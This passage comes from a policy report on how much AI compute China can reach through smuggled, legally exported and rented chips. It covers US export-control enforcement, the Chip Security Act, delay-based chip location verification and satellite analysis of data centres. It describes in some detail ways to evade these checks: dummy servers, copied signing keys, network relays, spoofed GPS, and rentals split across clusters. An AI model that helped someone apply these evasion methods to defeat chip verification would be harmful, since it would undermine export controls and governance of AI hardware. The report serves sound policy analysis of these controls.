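ChinaTalk tried one independent check of Zakaria's supply-side count, and the two estimates matched, but mostly by luck. Zakaria put all the compute available to Chinese users, including chips they rent abroad, at 2.8 million H100e. His colleague Nick Corvino, working separately, estimated how much compute the country's AI services and training runs would need and got the same figure. Corvino first calculated a minimum of 558,000 H100e, then divided it by the share of all Chinese chips that he thinks are working at any moment, which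 he set at 20 per cent. With 10 per cent his answer would have been 5.6 million, and with 30 per cent 1.9 million.

Several hundred thousand H100e have probably gone to China illegally, and not much more than that. They are unlikely to be in one place, because many traders sell a few dozen chips a month and typical orders are for a few hundred. Zakaria doubts how much of this hardware works in large clusters, because Nvidia will not service it. The Chinese government could probably trace much of it, so an international inspectorate with China's cooperation would be in a much better position to find it than US investigators are.

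### Export rules and their enforcement

The definition of a smuggled chip has changed almost every year. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for exporting the most powerful AI chips to China, based on how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the restricted chips but had slower connections. Chinese customers bought roughly 120,000 of each before the Commerce Department restricted them in October 2023. Nvidia then offered the much slower H20, which was legal to export without a licence until April 2025. The department lifted its restriction on the H20 in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

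On 13 January 2026 the department opened a legal route for exporting the H200 to China. The chip has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the terms. Officials now judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users, and the chips must pass through a US laboratory for testing, which lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff. Sellers must identify the final users, restrict resale and disclose who will have remote access.

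Some researchers estimate that the cap would allow China just under a million H200s. That would be more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled by the end of 2025, although Beijing may not let its companies buy that many. A legal supply could make smuggling H200s pointless, but it would do less to reduce smuggling of Blackwell chips, which the rule does not cover and which the Financial Times described as the most sought-after on the black market. Legal sales also create a new tracking problem. US officials will know the first Chinese buyer of each licensed chip, but Tang and Tran expect them to have great difficulty tracing chips after that, since a buyer can pass them on and shell companies can disguise the real owner.

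The record of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces these rules, suggests that it can find large schemes, but slowly. According to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), the joint statement on Megaspeed said that the bureau's own monitoring had spotted suspicious activity and that 17 people had been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations. Commerce also claims an eighteen-fold increase in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration. But it added Megaspeed to the Entity List 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company, and only after two weeks of intense public attention to Megaspeed's links with Nvidia. The department had not added anyone to the list since October 2025.

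Investigations abroad also depend on other governments. Singapore joined the visit to Megaspeed, but it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls and acts only if someone has broken its own laws, for example by making a false declaration. Delays in investigations also affect the smuggling estimates. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case long before the public heard of it, so investigators may know of other cases that Epoch AI does not.

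Congress may help the bureau get more tips. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the bill would give BIS 120 days to open a secure channel for reports and 60 days to start investigating any credible report, and would bar employers from punishing staff for coming forward. The House must also pass the bill, but does not appear to have voted on it.

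Whistleblower rewards suit chip smuggling because moving thousands of servers takes brokers, drivers and warehouse staff, any of whom might want the money. A tenth of a $100 million fine would be $10 million. But the award depends on the government collecting a fine, which it can do far more easily from a US manufacturer than from a defunct shell company in Malaysia. The rewards would therefore encourage reports about sellers with US assets more than reports about the people who deliver the chips to their final destination.

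### Rented chips abroad

A Chinese company can use Nvidia's best chips without smuggling them, by renting them over the internet from a data centre in Malaysia or the United States. US rules have generally permitted this as long as the customer is not under sanctions. Zakaria estimates that Chinese users have access to about a million H100e in this way (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). That is more than twice his estimate for smuggled chips and, if he is right, makes renting the largest single source of Chinese compute.

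These chips are probably among the 15.7 million H100e that Epoch AI has traced to an owner, but outsiders do not know who is using them. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would answer. He based his estimate on reports about particular projects, such as a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered arrangements.

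Long-distance communication delays are not a convincing reason to doubt, as Zakaria does, that Chinese companies can train large models on this hardware. During training, the chips mainly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and it hardly matters if the engineer's instructions take a fraction of a second longer to arrive. Senator Maria Cantwell has also cited press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in data centres overseas, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. China's restrictions on sending its citizens' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than distance.

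Rented chips should in principle be easier to supervise than smuggled ones, because the provider meters every customer's use for billing and can cut a customer off at once. But the provider may not know who is using the chips. Tang and Tran note reports of Chinese users who rented through intermediaries in countries with lax rules. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed making cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would explicitly extend export-control law to cloud services.

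In November 2026 BIS issued an interim rule without waiting for the bill. According to MeriTalk, a chip supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is equal to about 760 of them. The rule also covers capacity for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, except for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States that meet reporting requirements.

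The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, so a customer cannot escape it by spreading a project across them. Separate small rentals under different names are harder to catch. Members of Tang and Tran's working group estimated that if a customer could divide a job among ten clusters, regulators would have to set their threshold about ten times lower to notice it. Regulators would then have to examine many more ordinary customers, and cloud companies would need to compare payment details and patterns of use across seemingly unrelated accounts. Stricter control of renting could also revive smuggling, because a company that loses its rented chips has more reason to buy some on the black market.

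## Can a chip prove where it is, and should the law require it?

In the Supermicro case, a US export officer allegedly inspected thousands of dummy servers without noticing that the real ones had gone. Modern AI chips can prove their identity with a secret key stored inside them, a test the dummies would have failed. If a trusted computer also times the chip's answer, it can calculate the chip's maximum possible distance. Researchers call this delay-based or ping-based location verification. The US Congress is close to requiring some kind of location check for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

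### How timing limits distance

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) explains that Nvidia puts a digital certificate in each of its data-centre chips during production. The chip also holds a matching secret key, which it uses to sign messages. Anyone with the certificate can check a signature but cannot forge one. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key sits directly on the chip and is very small and difficult to remove.

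A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a challenge containing a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server stops the clock and checks the signature. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is different every time. A decoy computer near the server cannot answer for the chip, because it doesn't have the chip's signing key. It could only pass the challenge on to the real chip, and the clock would keep running while it did so.

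The elapsed time limits how far the chip can be from the server, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fibre, light travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometres between the server and the chip. In general, d ≤ vt/2, where d is the distance, v the speed of the signal and t the round-trip time.

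Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, and a server in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away, gets a reply from it in 8 milliseconds. A direct link would have taken 3 milliseconds, but cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. The reply time therefore shows only that the chip is within 800 kilometres of the server. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The rest of mainland China is also too far away. But the 800-kilometre circle includes Singapore and parts of Indonesia, so the reply does not prove that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, or even in Malaysia.

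Using more servers narrows the area where the chip could be. If a second server, in Bangkok, gets a reply in 13 milliseconds, the chip must also be within 1,300 kilometres of Bangkok, somewhere in the overlap of the two circles. This rules out Singapore, which is about 1,400 kilometres from Bangkok. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the precision of such methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the algorithm and other conditions.

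A smuggler can slow a chip's reply but cannot speed it up beyond the physical limit. Added delay only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. A chip in Shenzhen cannot reply to Singapore in 8 milliseconds, whatever its owner does to the network. An owner in Kuala Lumpur who slowed the replies could no longer prove that the chip was outside China. According to AI Frontiers, heavy delays could stretch the possible area across the whole globe, which would itself make regulators suspicious.

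Delays are a bigger problem when software estimates where a chip probably is than when it rules out places the chip cannot be. An owner who slows some replies more than others might shift the estimate. IAPS therefore separates the anti-smuggling problem, which is showing that a chip is outside a banned country, from the general problem of locating a chip anywhere in the world. It thinks a solution to the anti-smuggling problem is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible, while the general problem still has several unresolved difficulties. An authority that wanted to know which building a chip was in would face the general problem.

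The size of the circle also depends on the assumed signal speed. Some schemes get smaller circles by assuming typical internet speeds, but IAPS warns that an adversary could send signals faster through "dark fibre", private optical cable that carries no other traffic. Assuming the full speed of light in fibre closes that loophole, though a radio link could still be faster, at almost 300,000 kilometres a second. A cautious verifier can assume that speed instead, which makes the circle larger but keeps the proof valid. An 8-millisecond round trip would then put the chip within 1,200 kilometres, still less than half the distance to Shenzhen.

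How well the method works depends on geography. Singapore is far enough from China to leave a comfortable margin for network delays, but Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. To rule out China, a server in Hanoi would have to receive the chip's reply in little more than a millisecond, so it would need to be close to the chip and well connected to it. The time the chip takes to sign the challenge counts towards that limit, because the server cannot distinguish it from travel time.

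### Chips that do not answer

A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is outside China, but a missing reply proves very little. The chip may be broken, switched off, still in a box, or in a data centre kept offline for security. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that delay-based checks give little visibility during shipping and warehousing, before the chips are installed. This is a serious gap, because many diverted chips leave their legal route at that stage. Timed replies would not have shown what happened to Megaspeed's missing processors, which may simply have been in storage.

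Regulators would learn more from missing replies by looking at groups of chips than at single chips. If one per cent of a customer's 10,000 chips stop responding over a year, maintenance is the likely explanation. If 5,000 chips from one shipment never respond, or all stop in the same week, an investigator has a good reason to visit. *Location Verification for AI Chips* suggests grouping chips by buyer or shipping company, and watching for sudden changes in a chip's usual reply time, which may mean that someone has moved it, although a change in the network can also alter reply times.

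A stolen key is a worse problem than a chip that doesn't answer, because it can produce a false pass. Someone could copy the secret key from a chip in China to an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would then answer promptly in the chip's place. Petrie says that removing the key takes highly specialised tools, and AI Frontiers adds that a motivated actor might try anyway. An ordinary smuggler would have to do this for thousands of chips. A government has better laboratories and more to gain, and IAPS accepts that moderately or highly advanced adversaries could manipulate delay-based checks. It expects that combining the checks with a central chip register would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-state groups. The method is therefore better suited to detecting commercial smuggling than a secret government project.

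Location software mostly can't help find chips that smugglers have already taken to China. The people holding those chips have no reason to install it, and if a chip never connects to a landmark server, investigators have no response times from which to estimate its location. Making the software compulsory would help with new chips.

### Satellites, inspectors and fingerprints

Another option is satellite positioning, which is accurate to within a few metres under good conditions. But its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and the device has to report its own position honestly. IAPS says that someone can fake GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), El Español's account of an IEEE Spectrum report, compares chip tracking to Apple's Find My, which shows people where they left their phone. The comparison is misleading for timed replies,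 which can't show the street or building and have to work even when the owner wants to deceive the checker.

Another option is to infer a chip's location from its network, for example its internet address. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which need a licence for export to China, at internet addresses that appeared to be Chinese. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's caution that a relay could have routed traffic through China while the machines were elsewhere. A relay could also make a machine in China appear to be in Malaysia. A signed and timed reply would rule out such deception, provided the key was still secret.

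Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways to track AI chips in a report, and Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The researchers assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. Video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and network-based methods all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

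The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them. The large number of scenarios adds limited confidence, because nobody knows how often smugglers would defeat either method and the simulations had to assume rates. But the result is plausible, because a server can repeat a check every day for almost nothing while an inspector has to travel. CSET recommends physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases. IAPS suggests using timed replies first, then sending inspectors or asking for a video tour when something looks wrong. It warns that the owner can stage the tour or fake it with AI.

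An inspector can also use attestation during a visit. If the officer in the Supermicro case had been able to make each server sign a challenge on the spot, dummy machines would have been useless. An inspector on site can confirm that the chip is in the room, which a landmark server hundreds of kilometres away cannot do. The inspector can then identify the chip by its signature rather than by a printed label, which does not prove that it is the right chip.

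Hardware fingerprints could one day make stolen keys less useful. Chips of the same design behave slightly differently because of tiny manufacturing differences, and Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising a chip by its behaviour instead of a stored key. Their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. Those tests did not settle whether the method would work for enforcement, which would require distinguishing hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model as they age and change temperature, and resisting attempts to imitate a fingerprint.

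### From H100 demonstration to Nvidia's own software

Transformer reports that the timing method worked in a demonstration on Nvidia H100s that used rented Google cloud servers as landmarks, which suggests that a verifier would not have to build a new network. The report does not say how precisely the demonstration located the chips. IAPS worked through the case of Japan and China using real response times between cities, but those times came from ordinary servers, so they cannot show how quickly a chip signs a challenge or how often a chip in its declared location would fail the test.

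Nvidia has built its own version, an optional program for data-centre operators that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had demonstrated it privately, and TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* relays the report. The feature was to appear first on the Blackwell generation, which has better attestation functions. Nvidia was studying how to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations, which include the H100 and A100 chips that smugglers moved in large numbers.

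Nvidia has not published measurements of its tracking software's accuracy. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* says, citing Reuters, that the software is about as precise as standard internet geolocation services. That would usually be good enough to identify a country, but it may not be near a border. The comparison also assumes cooperative users, while a location check for smuggling has to work with uncooperative ones.

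The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, collects much more than reply times. According to CafeF, which cites The Register, it records each chip's power use, temperature, hardware status, configuration and network delay. The chip's certificate authenticates this information before it goes to Nvidia. Power use and temperature help an operator spot faulty machines, but they could also reveal when a cluster is busy, so the software requires more trust than a timed reply alone would.

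Until recently customers could choose whether to install the program, so it was nearly useless against smugglers, who would decline. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the program at some overseas "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing. The announcement came days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Commerce Department auditors will be able to use the results and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The program already covers more than 100,000 chips, which is probably around one per cent of the world's AI compute or less, depending on the chips' generation.

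Under the new policy, a neocloud that won't install the program breaks Nvidia's terms, which makes a refusal informative. But TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties or enforcement procedures. Nvidia would also be using its own software and servers to check customers it profits from. Independent auditors would need access to the raw replies to be sure that Nvidia was reporting all suspicious cases.

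### What the Chip Security Act would require

US export rules have included location checks before. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes how BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, made one type of pre-approval for overseas data centres depend on whether the applicant could show that chips had not left the country. BIS mentioned delay-based checks as a possible method. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS abolished its special authorisation for data centres in November 2026, along with the rest of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule.

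The Chip Security Act would apply much more widely. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced a companion bill six days later. The White House gave the idea some support that July, when its AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote.

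The committee's text, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The original bill allowed 180 days. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". This duty applies "to the maximum extent practicable" and only with techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law.

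The mechanism can be software, firmware (the basic software built into a device), hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site, so it need not be in the chip. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, presents audits as the option for data centres not connected to the internet. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review, companies could also meet the requirement with formal statements about where their chips are.

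This flexibility could make the law very weak. Sworn statements would not have helped in the Supermicro case, where the paperwork was allegedly false. The CSET team would initially let companies use any method that passes its four tests, but it judges that only timed replies and physical inspections do. If Commerce also accepted sworn statements, companies could legally choose that cheaper option and avoid the useful checks.

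Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, reasonably objects that the word "periodic" in the audit provision does not require surprise visits. An owner who knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it or move the evidence. Commerce could solve this by requiring random dates or very short notice in its regulations. It would still need enough inspectors, and AI Frontiers describes BIS as badly underfunded.

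The bill would also require chipmakers to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turns up somewhere other than the place on its export licence, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says they would have to report credible evidence of tampering or unauthorised use as well. This duty may be as important as the technology, because chipmakers could no longer keep suspicious results to themselves.

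The bill bars anyone from interpreting it as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The clause keeps Commerce from using this law to demand either mechanism, but it does not forbid a chipmaker to build one or a later Congress to require it. Supporters who quote the clause therefore overstate it when they claim that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

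The bill has not yet become law. In July 2026 its sponsors got it into a package of amendments to the Senate's annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In November, Huang resigned following reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and support for the bill then grew. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days after he resigned. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last congressional leader to agree to keep the bill in the final defence package. Eastland reported that negotiators had made only minimal changes, although they had not released the text by 4 December. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, but both chambers still have to pass this one and the president has to sign it.

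### Arguments over the bill

Supporters mainly argue that a small expense could help curb smuggling worth billions of dollars. IAPS estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. According to Transformer, IAPS also estimated that 100 to 500 new landmark servers would be needed near major data centres around the world, at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, so the estimate of under $1 million only makes sense for a small network near likely smuggling routes. A dozen servers, the minimum that the Foundation for American Innovation mentions, would cost $300,000 a year. Even the highest figure, $12.5 million a year, is half a per cent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

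CSET expects location checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would prevent. CNAS (2025) presents the software as a way for an honest owner to prove that a chip is not in China. Owners who can do that might get export licences more easily, and AI Frontiers suggests that the checks could help American companies sell to countries that have good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Some supporters have a commercial interest. GeoComply, which urges Congress to pass the bill in *The Chip Security Act* (2026), sells location verification.

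The chip industry's objection that tracking might not work has become hard to defend. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster's account is second-hand, the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Nvidia's own product is better evidence, because the company has shown that it can run location software on a large number of chips, though it hasn't shown that the software withstands someone determined to cheat.

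Some of the bill's backers evidently thought the details needed more study. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have had the government assess possible mechanisms, analyse their costs and recommend a feasible set. Industry groups had made a similar request a year earlier, calling for a full technical review before Congress legislated.

Security is a stronger objection. Nvidia says it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. A back door is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system. In July 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company over alleged back doors in the H20, including possible tracking and remote shutdown, according to TechInformed. Nvidia denied there were any. An AI Frontiers article cites the Clipper Chip, a US proposal of the 1990s that would have given the government access to encrypted communications.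 Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress replied there that a delay-based check does not reveal what a customer is computing, or even exactly where the chip is.

Burga is right about a bare timed reply. A monitoring program that reads a chip's power use and configuration is riskier, because any program that accepts messages from outside can contain mistakes. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) centres its case on this risk, warning that the bill would build an "attack surface", meaning more places where hackers can try to break in. Lava's research lends this some support. The firm found the B300s at Chinese addresses because their operators had left another Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet. It also discovered a flaw, which Nvidia has since fixed, that let outsiders crash the tool. That tool is not Fleet Intelligence, but it shows how monitoring software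 can expose the machines it monitors. A law that required only signed and timed replies would carry less of this risk.

China's suspicion matters less to the bill than the reaction of other buyers. The checks are meant to show that chips are outside China, so Beijing's opinion matters mainly for the chips that Nvidia may legally sell there. CSIS doubts that foreign customers would trust chips with American tracking features, and Transformer describes the fear that they would turn to Huawei instead. The House Rules Committee's draft of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) itself began by stating that American technology should be the foundation of the world's AI systems. For now buyers have few good alternatives, since Huawei's chips remain well behind Nvidia's in quality and quantity. That could change within a few years, and a requirement that applies only to American companies would then put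 them at a bigger disadvantage.

Nvidia also disputes that there is much smuggling to stop. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By autumn 2026 the company was saying that the diversion found in recent court cases amounted to "less than one half of one percent" and was tiny compared with the computing capacity China already had. But court cases include only the smuggling that investigators have discovered and prosecutors have charged. Epoch AI estimates, with much uncertainty, that all the chips smuggled into China provide about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute.

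Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that governments learn little from a chip's location unless they also know who uses it. That is true of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and it is a reason to supervise cloud companies as well. But it is still worth knowing that a chip has left the country where its buyer was supposed to keep it.

The bill's coverage is a more important limit for anyone worried about secret AI projects in general. Even perfect enforcement would leave much of the world's AI hardware without a location check. The bill applies to exported chips, so it would not help find an undeclared data centre in the United States or cover processors that China designs and makes for itself. Chips sold abroad before the rule takes effect seem to come under it only if someone re-exports them or transfers them again.

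According to Infobae, Foster plans to go further in 2027 by introducing a bill that would require every advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. Mobile networks do something similar when they refuse to register stolen phones. If a chip stopped working when it could not renew its licence, smugglers could no longer avoid the check by keeping the chip offline. But this would also be a form of remote shutdown, which Nvidia promises its customers it will not build. Anyone who gained control of the licensing system could shut down data centres in other countries.

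## What can satellites see of a data centre?

To find chips that do not report their location, an investigator has to look for the building that houses them. Anyone can buy satellite photographs of most places on Earth. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. The sharpest pictures show individual fans on a roof, but not the chips inside. From above, the main hall of an AI data centre is a large, pale, flat-roofed box that could be a warehouse. The equipment outside, especially the cooling, is more distinctive.

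### Why cooling stands out

Almost all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts therefore has to get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat, and the machines that do this need outside air. Many large sites use cooling towers, which release heat by evaporating water and look like blocks with a few big fans on top. Others use air-cooled chillers, which blow air over coils containing refrigerant and look like long boxes with rows of small fans.

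Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group maps AI data centres, lists two more signs: rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Factories also have substations and hospitals also have generators, and in China and the United Arab Emirates a data centre's substation may be indoors, so analysts look for all three signs together. Cooling is the most useful of the three because chips that draw more power need more of it, so it also indicates the size of the operation.

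What an analyst can identify depends on the image's resolution. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) considers 50 centimetres per pixel enough for most features, but the small fans on chillers are usually distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimetres per pixel. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images, but each pixel is 10 metres across, wider than a large cooling-tower fan. These images can still show when someone clears land or puts up a roof.

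### From fans to chips

Epoch AI usually starts its search for data centres with written evidence, such as company announcements, news reports and social media posts. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched those at a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. This search was practical because a county is small enough to search by eye and the researchers knew what to look for.

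Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, illustrates the later steps. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of products to model how cooling capacity relates to size. Its model gives 210.5 megawatts for these seven towers, or about 15 megawatts per fan. According to a permit document, the towers have a capacity of 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the standard industry conversion, every three gallons a minute remove about 4.4 kilowatts of heat, so the towers' cooling capacity is about 212 megawatts. The two figures differ by less than one per cent.

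Epoch AI next estimates how much power the computing equipment uses. It divides the towers' cooling capacity by an allowance for overhead, because they also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. It assumes by default that a Google facility draws at most 1.2 times as much power as its computing equipment, so 210 megawatts of cooling should serve between 175 and 210 megawatts of computing. But *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI's page on the site, lists only 79 megawatts for each building and does not explain the difference. Google may have installed spare towers. If 79 megawatts is right, an analyst with only the photograph would have overestimated the building's power by more than a factor of two. The permit would not have corrected this mistake, because it confirms the towers' capacity but not how much of it the chips need.

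To estimate the number of chips from a building's power, Epoch AI has to guess which chips are inside. It infers the type from what the owner had bought about three months before the building opened. For Google's chips, it also assumes that other computing equipment adds 74 per cent to the power rating of the chips alone. A 700-watt chip would then need about 1.2 kilowatts, and 79 megawatts would run roughly 65,000 of them. The type of chip matters because newer chips do more computation per watt. The three buildings now operating in Omaha have the same estimated power, but Epoch AI assigns 40,000 H100e to the one that opened in April 2024, 48,000 to the one from November 2024 and 111,000 to the one it thinks opened in June 2026. An investigator who doesn't know who owns a building can't look up the owner's purchases, and would have to accept this whole range.

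### How large are the errors?

Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what its model predicts, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. A photograph cannot resolve this uncertainty because, as FAS notes, it does not show how fast the fans are turning. In practice, the model has been more accurate than that range suggests. Its estimates were almost perfect in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity. In other cases, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value, such as an estimate based on a known number of chips. These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned it partly on the same reference data. Epoch AI also estimates that its power figure for a site will be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time.

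Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much bigger errors. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The cooling units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. AI data centres usually have visible cooling, but Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, even though it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

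Permits and company statements help catch such errors. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Air-quality permits list the number and capacity of backup generators, which companies often size to cover a site's peak demand, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. Permits also describe plans, which can change, while a photograph shows what the company has installed.

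Such paperwork is harder to find abroad. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* studies a campus in Inner Mongolia using satellite images, company disclosures and a local government announcement. To judge whether a building was running, Epoch AI looked for parked cars, water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured smears on the fans. The smears appear because satellites typically record different colours a fraction of a second apart, so a moving blade is in a slightly different place in each. Epoch AI estimates that the campus has 170 megawatts of computing equipment but only as much computing power as 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, this computing power is 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Memphis.

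*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a photograph is unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind. At the Horinger campus, two of the three zones have the heavy cooling that Epoch AI associates with AI, and the third does not. This suggests that the density of cooling is a useful clue, but Epoch AI already knew that Huawei had AI chips there, and the same equipment on an unknown building would be weaker evidence.

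### Checking what companies announce

FAS tested what ordinary satellite photographs add to public information at two known sites. One was a 100-megawatt data centre that Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before confirmed this. In April 2025 the company declared the "steel structures" complete, but a photograph taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. FAS notes that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". The company had also promised to open the data centre by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

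The other site was xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of one large substation there as 150 megawatts. A newer one looked about the same size, so FAS inferred another 150 megawatts, which agreed with the additional power xAI had requested. Epoch AI's estimates based on cooling were much less precise, ranging from about 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300.

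FAS found satellite photographs most useful for following construction, because cleared land, foundations and steel frames change over months and are easy to see. A finished data centre looks much the same whether it is busy or idle. Old images can also show what the roof now covers, such as foundations that may reveal where the builders planned to put rows of equipment. An analyst could use that layout to estimate the hall's capacity. An inspectorate that became suspicious of a building years later could still buy the pictures, provided a satellite had passed over at the right time.

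### What heat adds

A thermal camera can help show whether a finished data centre is running, which ordinary photographs leave unclear. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a 50-megawatt building on the Vineland campus in New Jersey that was reportedly in operation from October 2025. The building looked complete, but on 9 March 2026 SynMax, which sells such monitoring, found none of the heat a working data centre gives off. SynMax used drone imagery, which would be hard to obtain over a hostile country.

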